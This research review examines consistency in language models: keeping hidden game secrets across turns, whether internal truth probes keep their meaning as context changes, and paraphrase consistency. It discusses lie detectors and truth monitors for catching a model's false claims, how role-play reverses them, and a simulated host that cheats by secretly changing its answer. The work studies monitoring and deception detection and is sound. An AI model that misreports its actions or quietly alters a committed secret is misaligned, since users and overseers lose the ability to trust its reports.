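Baldelli and colleagues argue that the failures are unavoidable for any model that sees only the visible conversation. Call the conversation so far H and the user's new message x. The model draws its reply, y, from a distribution that depends on these alone:

y ~ π(· | H, x)

According to their theorem, no such agent can guarantee two things at once. Its replies must always be the ones that some fixed secret requires, and the conversation must leave at least one other secret possible until the rules of the game settle the matter. The proof runs as follows:

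1. Suppose that two secrets, s and s′, are both compatible with H.
2. The user can send a message x to which s and s′ require different replies. In Hangman, this could be a letter that only one of the two words contains.
3. The agent sees the same H and x whichever secret is the true one, so its reply has the same distribution in both cases.
4. One distribution cannot always give two different replies, so the agent must fail for at least one of the secrets.

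One test of this is a simple program that counts the letters in the user's opening message and takes the word at that position in a dictionary as its secret. If the message has 57 letters, the secret is the 57th word. The program counts again at every turn and gets the same word, so its replies are always consistent. It uses only public text, and many words still fit a pattern shown to the player, such as "_ a _ _ e _". The program meets both conditions as Baldelli and colleagues define them.

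The proof fails for this program at the third step, which compares two games with the same conversation but different secrets. No such games exist here, because the same opening message always gives the same word. If the program also counted the letters in its own randomly worded greeting, the word could even vary between games with identical opening messages.

The proof does exclude a secret that could have been different given the same transcript. If "privately choose" means drawing a word independently of everything in the conversation, the theorem is correct, for the same reason as the cache argument. But a host can play an honest game of Hangman without choosing the word that way. The secrecy is then weaker, since anyone who knew the program could work out the word. That matters little in Hangman but could matter a great deal in a negotiation, where a chatbot might have to conceal the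 lowest price its side would accept.

Baldelli and colleagues come close to this point when they note that a model which always picks the most probable token would reveal the same secret every time it received the same prompt.

The theorem therefore doesn't explain why GPT-OSS 120B passed only 12% of the Hangman tests. The model clearly favoured "planet", which it revealed more often than any other word. It could have treated "planet" as its word from the start and rejected all others, but it more often confirmed several words. A transformer can in principle derive a word from the opening message and use it at every turn, so this part of the failure seems to come from what the models learned.

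No one knows how large that part is. A model would have to derive the word and check letters against it within a limited number of layers, without writing anything down. None of these studies trained a model to do this, and Kocakir and Ugurdag consider it an open question whether training could work. Researchers could find out by switching off a model's written reasoning and rewarding it for giving consistent answers across copies of a game. If the model then passed new games, the obstacle was a lack of training. If it still failed after extensive practice, its layers may be unable to do the task.

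### Unwritten states that models do have

Models can represent things that the text never states. The best-known example comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer trained on lists of moves until it could continue a game with legal ones. The lists never describe the board, but probes could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives the probes' error rates as 1.7% for the trained model and 26.2% for the same network with random weights.

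A probe can pick up information that a model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the activations to represent a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler encoding of the board, in which each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is. Researchers can alter a square in this encoding by adding a list of numbers to the activations.

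The Othello model does what the cache argument allows. The moves determine the board completely, so the model has nothing to choose.

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a poem, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit", and it then ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

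This counts against Huang and colleagues' broader conclusion that language models react to the text and don't plan ahead, because the planned word shaped a whole line before the model wrote that word. However, the model had to keep the word in mind for only a few words before writing it, whereas a Hangman host must do so through many turns of someone else's guesses. The activations also represented more than one possible rhyme, so it isn't clear that the model had committed to "rabbit".

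Models can also represent one thing while writing about another. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* describes an experiment in which the model repeated a sentence under instructions either to think about an unrelated concept or not to think about it. Its activations represented the concept more strongly when the instructions were to think about it. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* reports a similar effect in three model families, including a model with only 270 million parameters. But the prompts named the concept, so these models did not have to come up with it themselves.

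Some models form an answer before they write any reasoning. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before the reasoning began. On most tasks the probes scored above 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found changed the answer more than half the time. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compares the answer readable from a model's activations with its written reasoning, and describes cases where the text looks like real deliberation but the activations indicate that it isn't.

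These experiments show that a model can do a lot of computation without visible text, but not that it can make an arbitrary choice and keep it over several turns. To test whether it can, researchers could train a probe to read the chosen number from the model's activations just after the model says it has chosen one. If the probe read 7, and changing the activations to represent 4 made the model answer "yes" to 4 and "no" to 7 for the rest of the game, the model would have latent state persistence. The probe would have to stay accurate throughout the game, and probes for truth do not always stay accurate.

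### Keeping the reasoning

Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they reply. Huang and colleagues tested its effect with a magic trick. The user tells the model to think of four numbers, such as 5, 2, 7 and 3, repeat them, and move the first one to the end, which gives 2, 7, 3, 5, 2, 7, 3, 5. Moving the first three into the middle leaves a 5 at each end. The model sets the first 5 aside, and further steps remove all the remaining numbers but the last 5. The model then has to name the number it set aside and the one that remains, which should match.

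Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B did best, with 39 matches in 150 attempts, and two models had none. Among models with built-in reasoning, o3-mini had 145 matches and DeepSeek-R1 had all 150, but o4-mini had only 54. DeepSeek-R1 could have chosen its four numbers in its reasoning at the end and then worked through the whole trick in writing, so its perfect score does not mean that it had them in mind from the start.

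A secret written in hidden reasoning lasts only if the provider keeps the reasoning. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, many services discard it after each reply, which would explain how "galaxy" could become "jungle". But OpenAI now lets developers pass earlier reasoning back to the model, and newer Claude models keep it by default. A model with retained reasoning can host Hangman properly if it writes its word there. The word then stays in its context, hidden from the user. This solves the practical problem, but it isn't latent state persistence, because the model has written the word down.

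In Baldelli and colleagues' tests, retained reasoning also took up about ten times as much of the context as a private note, which was usually under 100 tokens. The note worked best when the software updated it after every turn. With these automatic updates, Qwen3 32B passed 92% of Hangman tests, compared with only 12% when the software left it to the model whether to update the note.

Four existing memory products passed between 0% and 14% of Hangman tests, because they store what appears in the conversation. One recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter H, but not the word the user was trying to guess.

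Even with a private note, the user has to trust that the host won't change its secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that cheated at Bulls and Cows by always giving the answer that left the most numbers possible. It never contradicted itself, but the average game went from 5.92 guesses to 8.37. They propose having a server, instead of the model, pick the number and score the guesses. Before the first guess, the server publishes a code calculated from the number and some random padding. At the end it reveals the number and the padding, so the user can repeat the calculation to check that the number never changed.

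## Do a model's internal signals for truth keep their meaning as the context changes?

Researchers studying whether probes stay accurate as the context changes have looked most closely at probes for truth. A reliable truth signal would let a monitor catch a chatbot saying things it represents as false.

### Building a truth probe

Lampinen and colleagues built a truth probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google released in 2025. They worked in four steps:

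1. They collected yes-or-no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They paired each question with a rewritten version that had the opposite answer, so that "yes" was right as often as "no".
2. They gave the model every question with both answers and recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No".
3. They fitted a linear classifier to 90% of the questions, to separate right answers from wrong ones.
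4. They tested the classifier on the other 10%.

A linear classifier multiplies each activation, h, by a coefficient, c, and adds up the results with a constant, b:

φ = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + b

The coefficients define a direction in activation space, and φ measures how far an answer lies along it. A positive φ means the probe classifies the answer as true.

To follow the signal through a conversation, the researchers used a margin score. It compares the right answer to each question, a⁺, with the wrong one, a⁻, and adds up the differences:

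margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Suppose the right answer to the question about sound scores 3 and the wrong one −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2 during a conversation, the question subtracts 3 instead. A negative margin means that, on the whole, the probe gives the wrong answers higher truth scores than the right ones. If a conversation raised or lowered every score by the same amount, the margin would not change.

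### Opposite day

In the simplest test, the user said it was "opposite day", and the prompt then showed the model answering two questions wrongly. The margin on new science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both effects also appeared in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer.

Gemma's own answers had also changed. It answered 99.0% of general questions correctly with no earlier conversation, but only 11.8% on opposite day. The probe might therefore have detected which answer the situation called for. On ordinary questions that is also the true answer, because developers train chat models to be truthful.

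The researchers refitted the probe on data that included opposite-day questions, for which the expected answer is the wrong one. The new probe separated right answers from wrong ones on both ordinary and opposite-day questions. Gemma's activations therefore still distinguished the right answers when the model was mostly giving wrong ones.

### Conversations that reverse the signal

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had written the chatbot's side. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, even with the refitted probe.

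Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because for the consciousness questions the researchers had to count as factual some answers that philosophers dispute, such as a denial that the model has subjective experience.

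The signal reversed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own side of the discussion about consciousness. The role the model was playing mattered more than who had written the conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it, and the margin swung back and forth as they took turns. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back, though not above zero.

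Stories changed the signal much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, supposedly written by Gemma, hardly changed it. A story about a language model that became conscious, and had the same name as the model under test, changed it somewhat more. The reversal was weaker in the smaller, 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and largely absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

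A reversed signal also matters for steering, which means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. The researchers found a direction that predicted, just before the model answered, whether the correct answer was "yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing along this direction made Gemma answer "yes" more often. The same push made it answer "no" more often after the chakras conversation, but "yes" more often after the consciousness conversation, as intended.

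The researchers read the main signal only after the answer was already in the text, and their steering experiment used a different signal. They therefore could not show that the main signal influences what Gemma says. They also tested only a few conversations.

### Changing the words

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether true and false statements remain separable in a model's internal representations, rather than in its answers, when the statements are altered. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered set, so a probe could not fail merely because it had been trained only on the original statements. In total, they trained and tested over 2,000 probes on ten models.

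The measure of separation was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. On simple statements in their original wording, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as the model assigned lower probability to the wording, both for questions the model normally answered correctly and for the rest. With one type of probe, it fell most steeply in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and barely fell in the small Gemma 3 4B.

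Some of this decline is unsurprising, because a typo can garble the name a statement is about, and a person would also do worse on such a test. Translation is better evidence of brittleness, because it sharply reduced the separation even though the model did not assign lower probability to the translated sentences.

Negation did no harm in the same test, but *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had found otherwise. Its probes for LLaMA 30B, trained on other subjects, classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly but only 37–41% of the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53–60%. Haller and colleagues conclude that the fault lay in the trained probes, not in the model's representations.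 The two studies used different models, so newer models may also represent negation better.

### Changing what counts as true

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) kept the statements the same and changed the definition of truth. Some statements were neither true nor false. These were about either well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean, or invented names, such as "Norminsk" being in "Jamoates".

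The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then retrained it with one of the other groups counted as true, and checked how many true statements it no longer accepted. As a control, they also retrained it with random numbers counted as true. The table shows the percentage of true test statements lost, pooled over sixteen open models.

| Subject | Invented names counted as true | Fiction counted as true | Random numbers counted as true |
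|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Medical uses of drugs | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Word definitions | 32.7 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

For word definitions, the retrained probe rejected 47% of the true statements that the original had accepted. But for cities, invented names were barely more disruptive than random numbers.

The models' weights and activations stayed the same throughout and only the probe's labels changed, so it is misleading for Dies and colleagues to describe the losses as retracted beliefs. The experiment instead shows how statements are arranged inside the models. Statements with invented names lie close to factual ones, closer than famous fiction does, so a boundary redrawn to include them can exclude true statements.

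A second version did test the models' answers, by putting 100 fictional or invented statements before each question. Compared with no preamble, invented statements made the models stop calling 21–36% of the true statements true, depending on the subject, and fictional ones 18–26%. Some of that change may come from adding a long preamble of any kind.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that truth probes have a problem that more data of the same kind will not solve. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label with confidence, which excludes most disputed claims. The true statements that remain are also widely believed, easy to check online and likely to appear in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these properties would look like a truth probe. Similarly, an image classifier trained only on images of cows on grass and camels on sand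 may learn to recognise the ground rather than the animals.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether eight earlier probes had this problem. They had three models answer questions correctly as a helpful assistant and incorrectly as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could separate the right answers from the wrong ones just by recognising which instructions the model had received, so the researchers also placed both answers after the character's instructions.

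Another test compared a wrong answer that followed a formatting instruction with a right answer that did not. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the two answers were "[11]" and "(13)". The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
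| Simple true and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple statements plus questions that demand a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data included questions for which the instructions required the false answer, much like the opposite-day questions in the refitted Gemma probe. The other probes in the table usually ranked false answers that followed the instructions above true answers that didn't. The new probe's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because its training was designed to separate truth from following instructions. But it also did best on the characters' answers, which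 it had not trained on, scoring at least 0.900 for all three models.

### Would a truth signal be a belief?

Even an accurate probe may not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them and would buy shares according to his own predictions. Likewise, a probe may calculate the truth from activations that the model uses for something else.

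Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a language model could have beliefs even if it only predicts text. They say that critics who rule this out confuse a system's goal with its method. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, not for true beliefs, but true beliefs helped humans reproduce. Keeping track of what is true could similarly help a model predict text, though experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

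In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the same two philosophers propose four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it gives compatible verdicts on a statement, its negation and its paraphrases.
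- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when it decides what to write.

Gemma's signal did well on accuracy when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, however, the probe had to be read one way for science and the opposite way for chakras. This counts against uniformity, because Herrmann and Levinstein say that a direction whose meaning flips with the subject is not a single way of reading truth. They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time.

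Use is the hardest condition to check. One proposed test is to shift the model's activations for a statement such as "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and see whether the model starts to recommend a newspaper for the rain. This is a stronger test than getting the model to say "false" when asked about umbrellas, because the changed signal has to affect a decision.

On a rival view of belief, a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well, whether or not it has an internal signal for truth. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases each from kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf and social-science experiments. They asked 16 kinds of question about every case, covering probabilities, decisions and bets. They used a model's answers to some of these questions to infer a single number for its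 degree of belief about each case, then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions usually ranked cases correctly 80–95% of the time.

This is good evidence that the concept of belief is useful for describing such models, at least in decisions of this kind. But Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred beliefs changed as it reasoned, so it sometimes makes more sense to attribute a belief to one conversation than to the model's weights.

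### Did Gemma change its mind?

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play, which fits the swings in the two-sided argument and the weak effect of stories. Role-play is also compatible with a change in representation, since the activations certainly changed and the role would explain why. This leaves open whether the model still represented the ordinary answer somewhere while it played the role.

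There is evidence that a model's internal truth signal can keep its meaning when the context changes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures such as Charles Darwin. The researchers tested it on claims that were credible at the time but are now known to be false, such as the existence of an ether that carries light. Instructions to play the character changed what the model said but had little effect on its truth signal. A light form of additional training had the same result, moving the signal by only 0.05 on a scale from false (0) to true (1). When challenged, the lightly trained models defended these claims only 14% of the time.

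More intensive character training moved the signal by 0.12 and raised the rate of defence to 62%. The largest shift, 0.28, was for falsehoods about historical atrocities, in a model that misbehaved much more widely after being trained on bad medical advice. Unlike the conversations with Gemma, these methods changed the model's weights.

The remaining possibility is that the Gemma probe measured what the current character sincerely believes, rather than what is true. The margin reversed on subjects that Gemma had begun to answer incorrectly, and held for general facts that it still answered correctly. Opposite-day training rules out a probe that detects the expected answer, but a probe for sincere belief would pass that test, because someone playing opposite day still believes that the sun is larger than the Earth. A character who claims to be a god has different beliefs, so the same probe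 would reverse in the chakras conversation.

This is the most plausible explanation of the results, but it is not established. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on similar forced wrong answers did not reverse when Gemma 3 27B played characters with false beliefs. However, each of their tests used a single question after a short instruction, not a long conversation, and they read the activations at the end of the reply instead of at "Yes" or "No". Running their probe on the chakras conversation would help settle this. If it still identified the ordinary answers, Gemma would still represent them in a form that the other probe missed. If it reversed too, a long conversation probably has an effect that a short instruction does not.

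### Consequences for monitoring

Gemma's results show why testing a truth monitor on a few well-known facts during a conversation could be falsely reassuring. The monitor would give correct readings on questions about sound and planets but reversed readings on the subject under discussion. Automatic steering would be even riskier, because a correction that worked at the start of the conversation might later push the model in the wrong direction.

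Developers could instead copy a suspicious claim into an empty context and read the signal there. This should work for a claim about chakras, but not for "I have deleted the file", whose truth depends on what the model has just done. For such claims, a monitor has to read the signal within the conversation, so developers need to test it on long conversations and on examples that distinguish whether a claim is true from whether it is likely and whether the model is following instructions.

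Even those tests can miss a probe's weaknesses. On Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for misleading properties, but it scored 0.171 when right and wrong answers followed the same character's instructions.

Developers also have to decide which beliefs a lie must contradict. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a false claim can mislead a user whether or not the model is in character. By that definition, a detector could also flag a villain's dialogue in a story the user requested. If a lie instead means contradicting what the model believes at that moment, researchers need to know those beliefs before they can label test examples. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this is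 hard, because changing the context easily changes the model's beliefs, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an invitation to role-play.

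## Does a reworded question get the same answer?

Truth probes require access to a model's activations. A simpler test is to ask for the same fact in different words and compare the answers. A model has paraphrase consistency if it gives equivalent answers to questions that differ only in wording.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) ran an early systematic test of whether models complete a factual statement the same way when it is reworded, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They assembled 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations and had BERT and similar models fill in the blanks. A model contradicts itself if it names one network after "Homeland premiered on" and another after "Homeland originally aired on". The larger version of BERT gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs of patterns. It got 48.1% of facts right in the standard wording, but only 29.5%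 right in all the wordings.

The researchers also scored a trivial program that always gives the most common answer for each relation. It was perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time, so consistency has to be measured together with accuracy.

### Making and checking the paraphrases

Current models write their own answers instead of filling in blanks. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 of them on four benchmarks: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH-500 (harder maths). They produced the paraphrases in four steps:

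1. GPT-4.1 Mini rewrote each question several times, following a tip such as "reorder the clauses" or adopting a formal or casual tone.
2. A program discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1 Mini checked that each remaining version asked for exactly the same information.
4. A different model checked that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other.

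Five people then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this procedure in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The tested models always output the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer. For the two factual benchmarks, four of the tested models graded every answer, including their own, as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

### What the measures count

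Average accuracy can hide large differences in consistency. Suppose that model A always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, however they are worded, and always fails the other 20. Model B has an 80% chance of getting each wording right, independently of the others. With five wordings per question, the expected results are:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
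| All wordings correct | 80% | 33% |
| At least one wording correct | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Mismatch rate | 0% | 19% |
| Questions with both right and wrong answers | 0% | 67% |

Model B gets all five wordings right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and all five wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The mismatch rate is how often the original wording's result differs from the most common result across all the wordings.

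These scores also depend on the number of wordings. With nine wordings instead of five, model B would answer all nine correctly only 13% of the time, although the model would be no worse.

### Results for current models

The table shows the percentages for some of the models on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Original wording correct | Average | At least one correct | All correct | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
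| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 69.0 | 29.8 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20.4 | 21.3 | 43.1 | 8.5 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 75.5 | 44.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 81.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 | 69.8 | 9.5 |

Rewording changed average accuracy by a few points at most, but individual answers were much less stable. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the original questions right. It got at least one wording right for 49.2% of the questions and every wording right for 25.0%.

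Rewording questions can change a model's answers without changing its average accuracy, because gains and losses cancel out. Qwen3 1.7B got 65 of 385 TruthfulQA questions right in the original wording, and the same number by majority vote across wordings. But 22 correct answers became incorrect or missing, and 22 other questions gained a correct answer. Another 45 questions switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

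Faghih and colleagues report conflicting results in up to 47% of question sets, but judging by their own accuracy figures, this measure sometimes seems too low. They give 21% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA. Yet the model got at least one wording right in 85.7% of sets and every wording right in only 58.5%, so at least 27.2% must have contained conflicting results. Their "all correct" figures for maths are also uncertain, because the paper gives both 70.0% and 87.2% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K.

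Models are similarly inconsistent on multiple-choice tests, even though they can only choose from a short list. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of questions, on average, when the wording changed.

### Changing only the name

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* takes its alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. The resulting dataset, RedirectQA, has 15,888 alternative names for the subjects of 14,672 fact triples. Across 13 models, the type of name made a clear difference:

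- **Spelling variants**, such as "J M Coetzee" without the full stops, changed the result least often.
- **Common errors**, such as "Christian Ronaldo", generally came in between.
- **Other names and abbreviations** changed it most often. Initials were especially difficult, while long versions of a name were easier.

In 23.7% of question pairs in a pilot study, switching from the usual name to an alternative changed whether Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, answered correctly. The remaining pairs include many in which the model was wrong with both names. When it was right with the usual name, it failed with the alternative about 40% of the time. In other cases it was right only with the alternative. For example, it answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question called him Pepillo II.

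To find out whether models learn facts separately for each name, the researchers counted how often each subject appeared in the training text, both under the name in the question and under any name. The two counts tend to rise together, so they used partial correlations, which measure the link between one count and accuracy after removing what the other count explains. For Pythia-12B, the results were as follows, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one:

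| Name used in the question | Mentions under any name | Mentions under this name |
|---|---|---|
| Usual name | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Alternative name | 0.146 | 0.064 |

The results fit a model that shares facts across names but recalls them better under some names than others. Mentions under other names seemed to help, which should not happen if the model had learned a separate set of facts for each name. But changing the name mattered more than it should if all names gave equal access to the same facts. The correlations are weak, though, and the answers about famous people may simply be easier to guess.

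A model may also have stored a fact about a person without having learned that two names belong to that person. When Pythia-12B was asked directly whether two names referred to the same person, its balanced accuracy was only 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A person who had never heard of Pepillo II would fail the sport question too, so these errors show gaps in what the model has learned about names as well as in its access to facts.

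### Asking for several facts at once

A model can give Einstein's date of birth when asked for it directly, but get it wrong in an account of his life. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models for this inconsistency using SLAQ, a benchmark of 3,000 facts on 600 topics. The researchers asked the models, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters, for each fact separately and then for all five facts about a topic in one request.

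Almost every model did better on the separate questions. The short and long answers were both right or both wrong for 73–78% of facts, and in most of these cases both were wrong. Two different wrong dates counted as a match, so the models may have given the same answer less often than this figure suggests.

In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. According to ul Islam and colleagues, this may be because handling several requests makes retrieval harder. They also found that models were more likely to be right after a run of correct answers and more likely to be wrong after errors. The topics may partly explain this pattern, since a model that is more accurate on a subject will tend to get several facts about it right in a row.

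In four small models, the researchers also identified the components that mattered most for each answer. The short and long answers shared slightly more of these components when both were correct than when only one was, with an average overlap of 31.6% compared with 27.2%.

### Memory or the prompt

Wording can also determine whether a model answers from its training or from the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as "London is the capital of Poland", and then asked about the same fact. A model asked for Poland's capital could repeat "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from training.

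Qwen3 14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time when the prompt ended with an ordinary question, and 95% of the time when it ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". This difference of 95 percentage points is larger than the 80 that the paper's abstract gives as the largest effect of phrasing.

These endings differ in meaning as well as wording. A question straight after a statement resembles a reading-comprehension exercise, whereas "of course" suggests that the answer is common knowledge. The researchers also gave chat models plain text without the usual chat formatting, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real conversation. Still, the result shows that Qwen3 14B had stored the correct capitals, even though testing it with only the question would have given no sign of them.

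### Does a changed answer mean the fact is missing?

Qwen3 14B clearly had a fact and did not use it, but most inconsistent answers are harder to interpret.

Some changes in answer may come from near-ties. Suppose a model gives 1912 a probability of 31% and 1913 a probability of 30%. A paraphrase that shifts their scores by a few hundredths can reverse the order, and a program that always takes the most probable token will then print a different year. The model's probabilities have hardly changed, although the near-tie suggests that its answer was uncertain to begin with. Researchers can detect such cases by comparing the probabilities for each wording as well as the printed answers.

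When a model is close to declining a question, rewording can also change whether it answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o did not attempt 55.8% of the original questions and 63.6% of the paraphrased ones, and it gave both fewer correct and fewer incorrect answers to the paraphrased ones. Some of its inconsistency was therefore in whether it answered, which is less serious than giving two contradictory answers.

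Other answers may change because the paraphrase changed the question's meaning. On GSM8K, the human reviewers agreed with the automatic checks 92.4% of the time, and each question had an average of 8.44 paraphrases. If every disagreement was a faulty paraphrase and the faults were spread at random, about half of the question sets would contain at least one, which can be enough to make a model fail the "all correct" test.

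Faghih and colleagues tried a stricter check with GPT-5 as a second judge and concluded that their findings held. That is true for the weaker models, such as Llama 3 8B, whose mismatch rate fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. But the rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini, so faulty paraphrases may account for a third to a half of these stronger models' already low mismatch rates on GSM8K.

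Changes in meaning probably do not fully explain why rewording a question can change a model's answer. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that grade other models' work and finds no significant link between how close two versions of the instructions were in meaning and how stable the grades were. If changes in meaning were the main cause, closer paraphrases should have given more stable grades.

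The scoring method can also make a model look inconsistent. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions around the same questions. On one science test, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under a rigid scoring rule. When another model judged the meaning of the answers, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring.

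Their human reviewers still found some inconsistency. Across six benchmarks, the results were the same under all 12 sets of instructions for 73% of questions. The figure was 88% on SimpleQA, but much of that consistency probably came from the model failing every time. The model tested there was GPT-4.1 Mini, which Faghih and colleagues found got only about 16% of such questions right.

Guessing is a greater problem for the "at least one correct" measure. Faghih and colleagues treat one correct answer as strong evidence of stored knowledge because a question about a capital city has thousands of possible answers, but many questions have far fewer plausible answers. If a model can narrow a date to 20 years and guesses independently for each of nine wordings, it has a 37% chance of being right at least once.

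*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a similar bias in multiple-choice tests of large open models. Scores rose by 5–9 points when the researchers paraphrased only the correct option and counted its best version. A fair test would paraphrase each wrong option the same number of times and count its best version too.

If a model gets a fact right in eight wordings out of nine, it has probably stored the fact and failed to retrieve it for the ninth. One correct answer in nine could be luck. Researchers could estimate how much luck contributes by asking similar questions about facts that cannot have been in the training data. BERT's answers varied even for facts it got right in at least one wording. For those facts, 65.2% of pairs of wordings produced the same answer, compared with 48.1% for facts it never got right.

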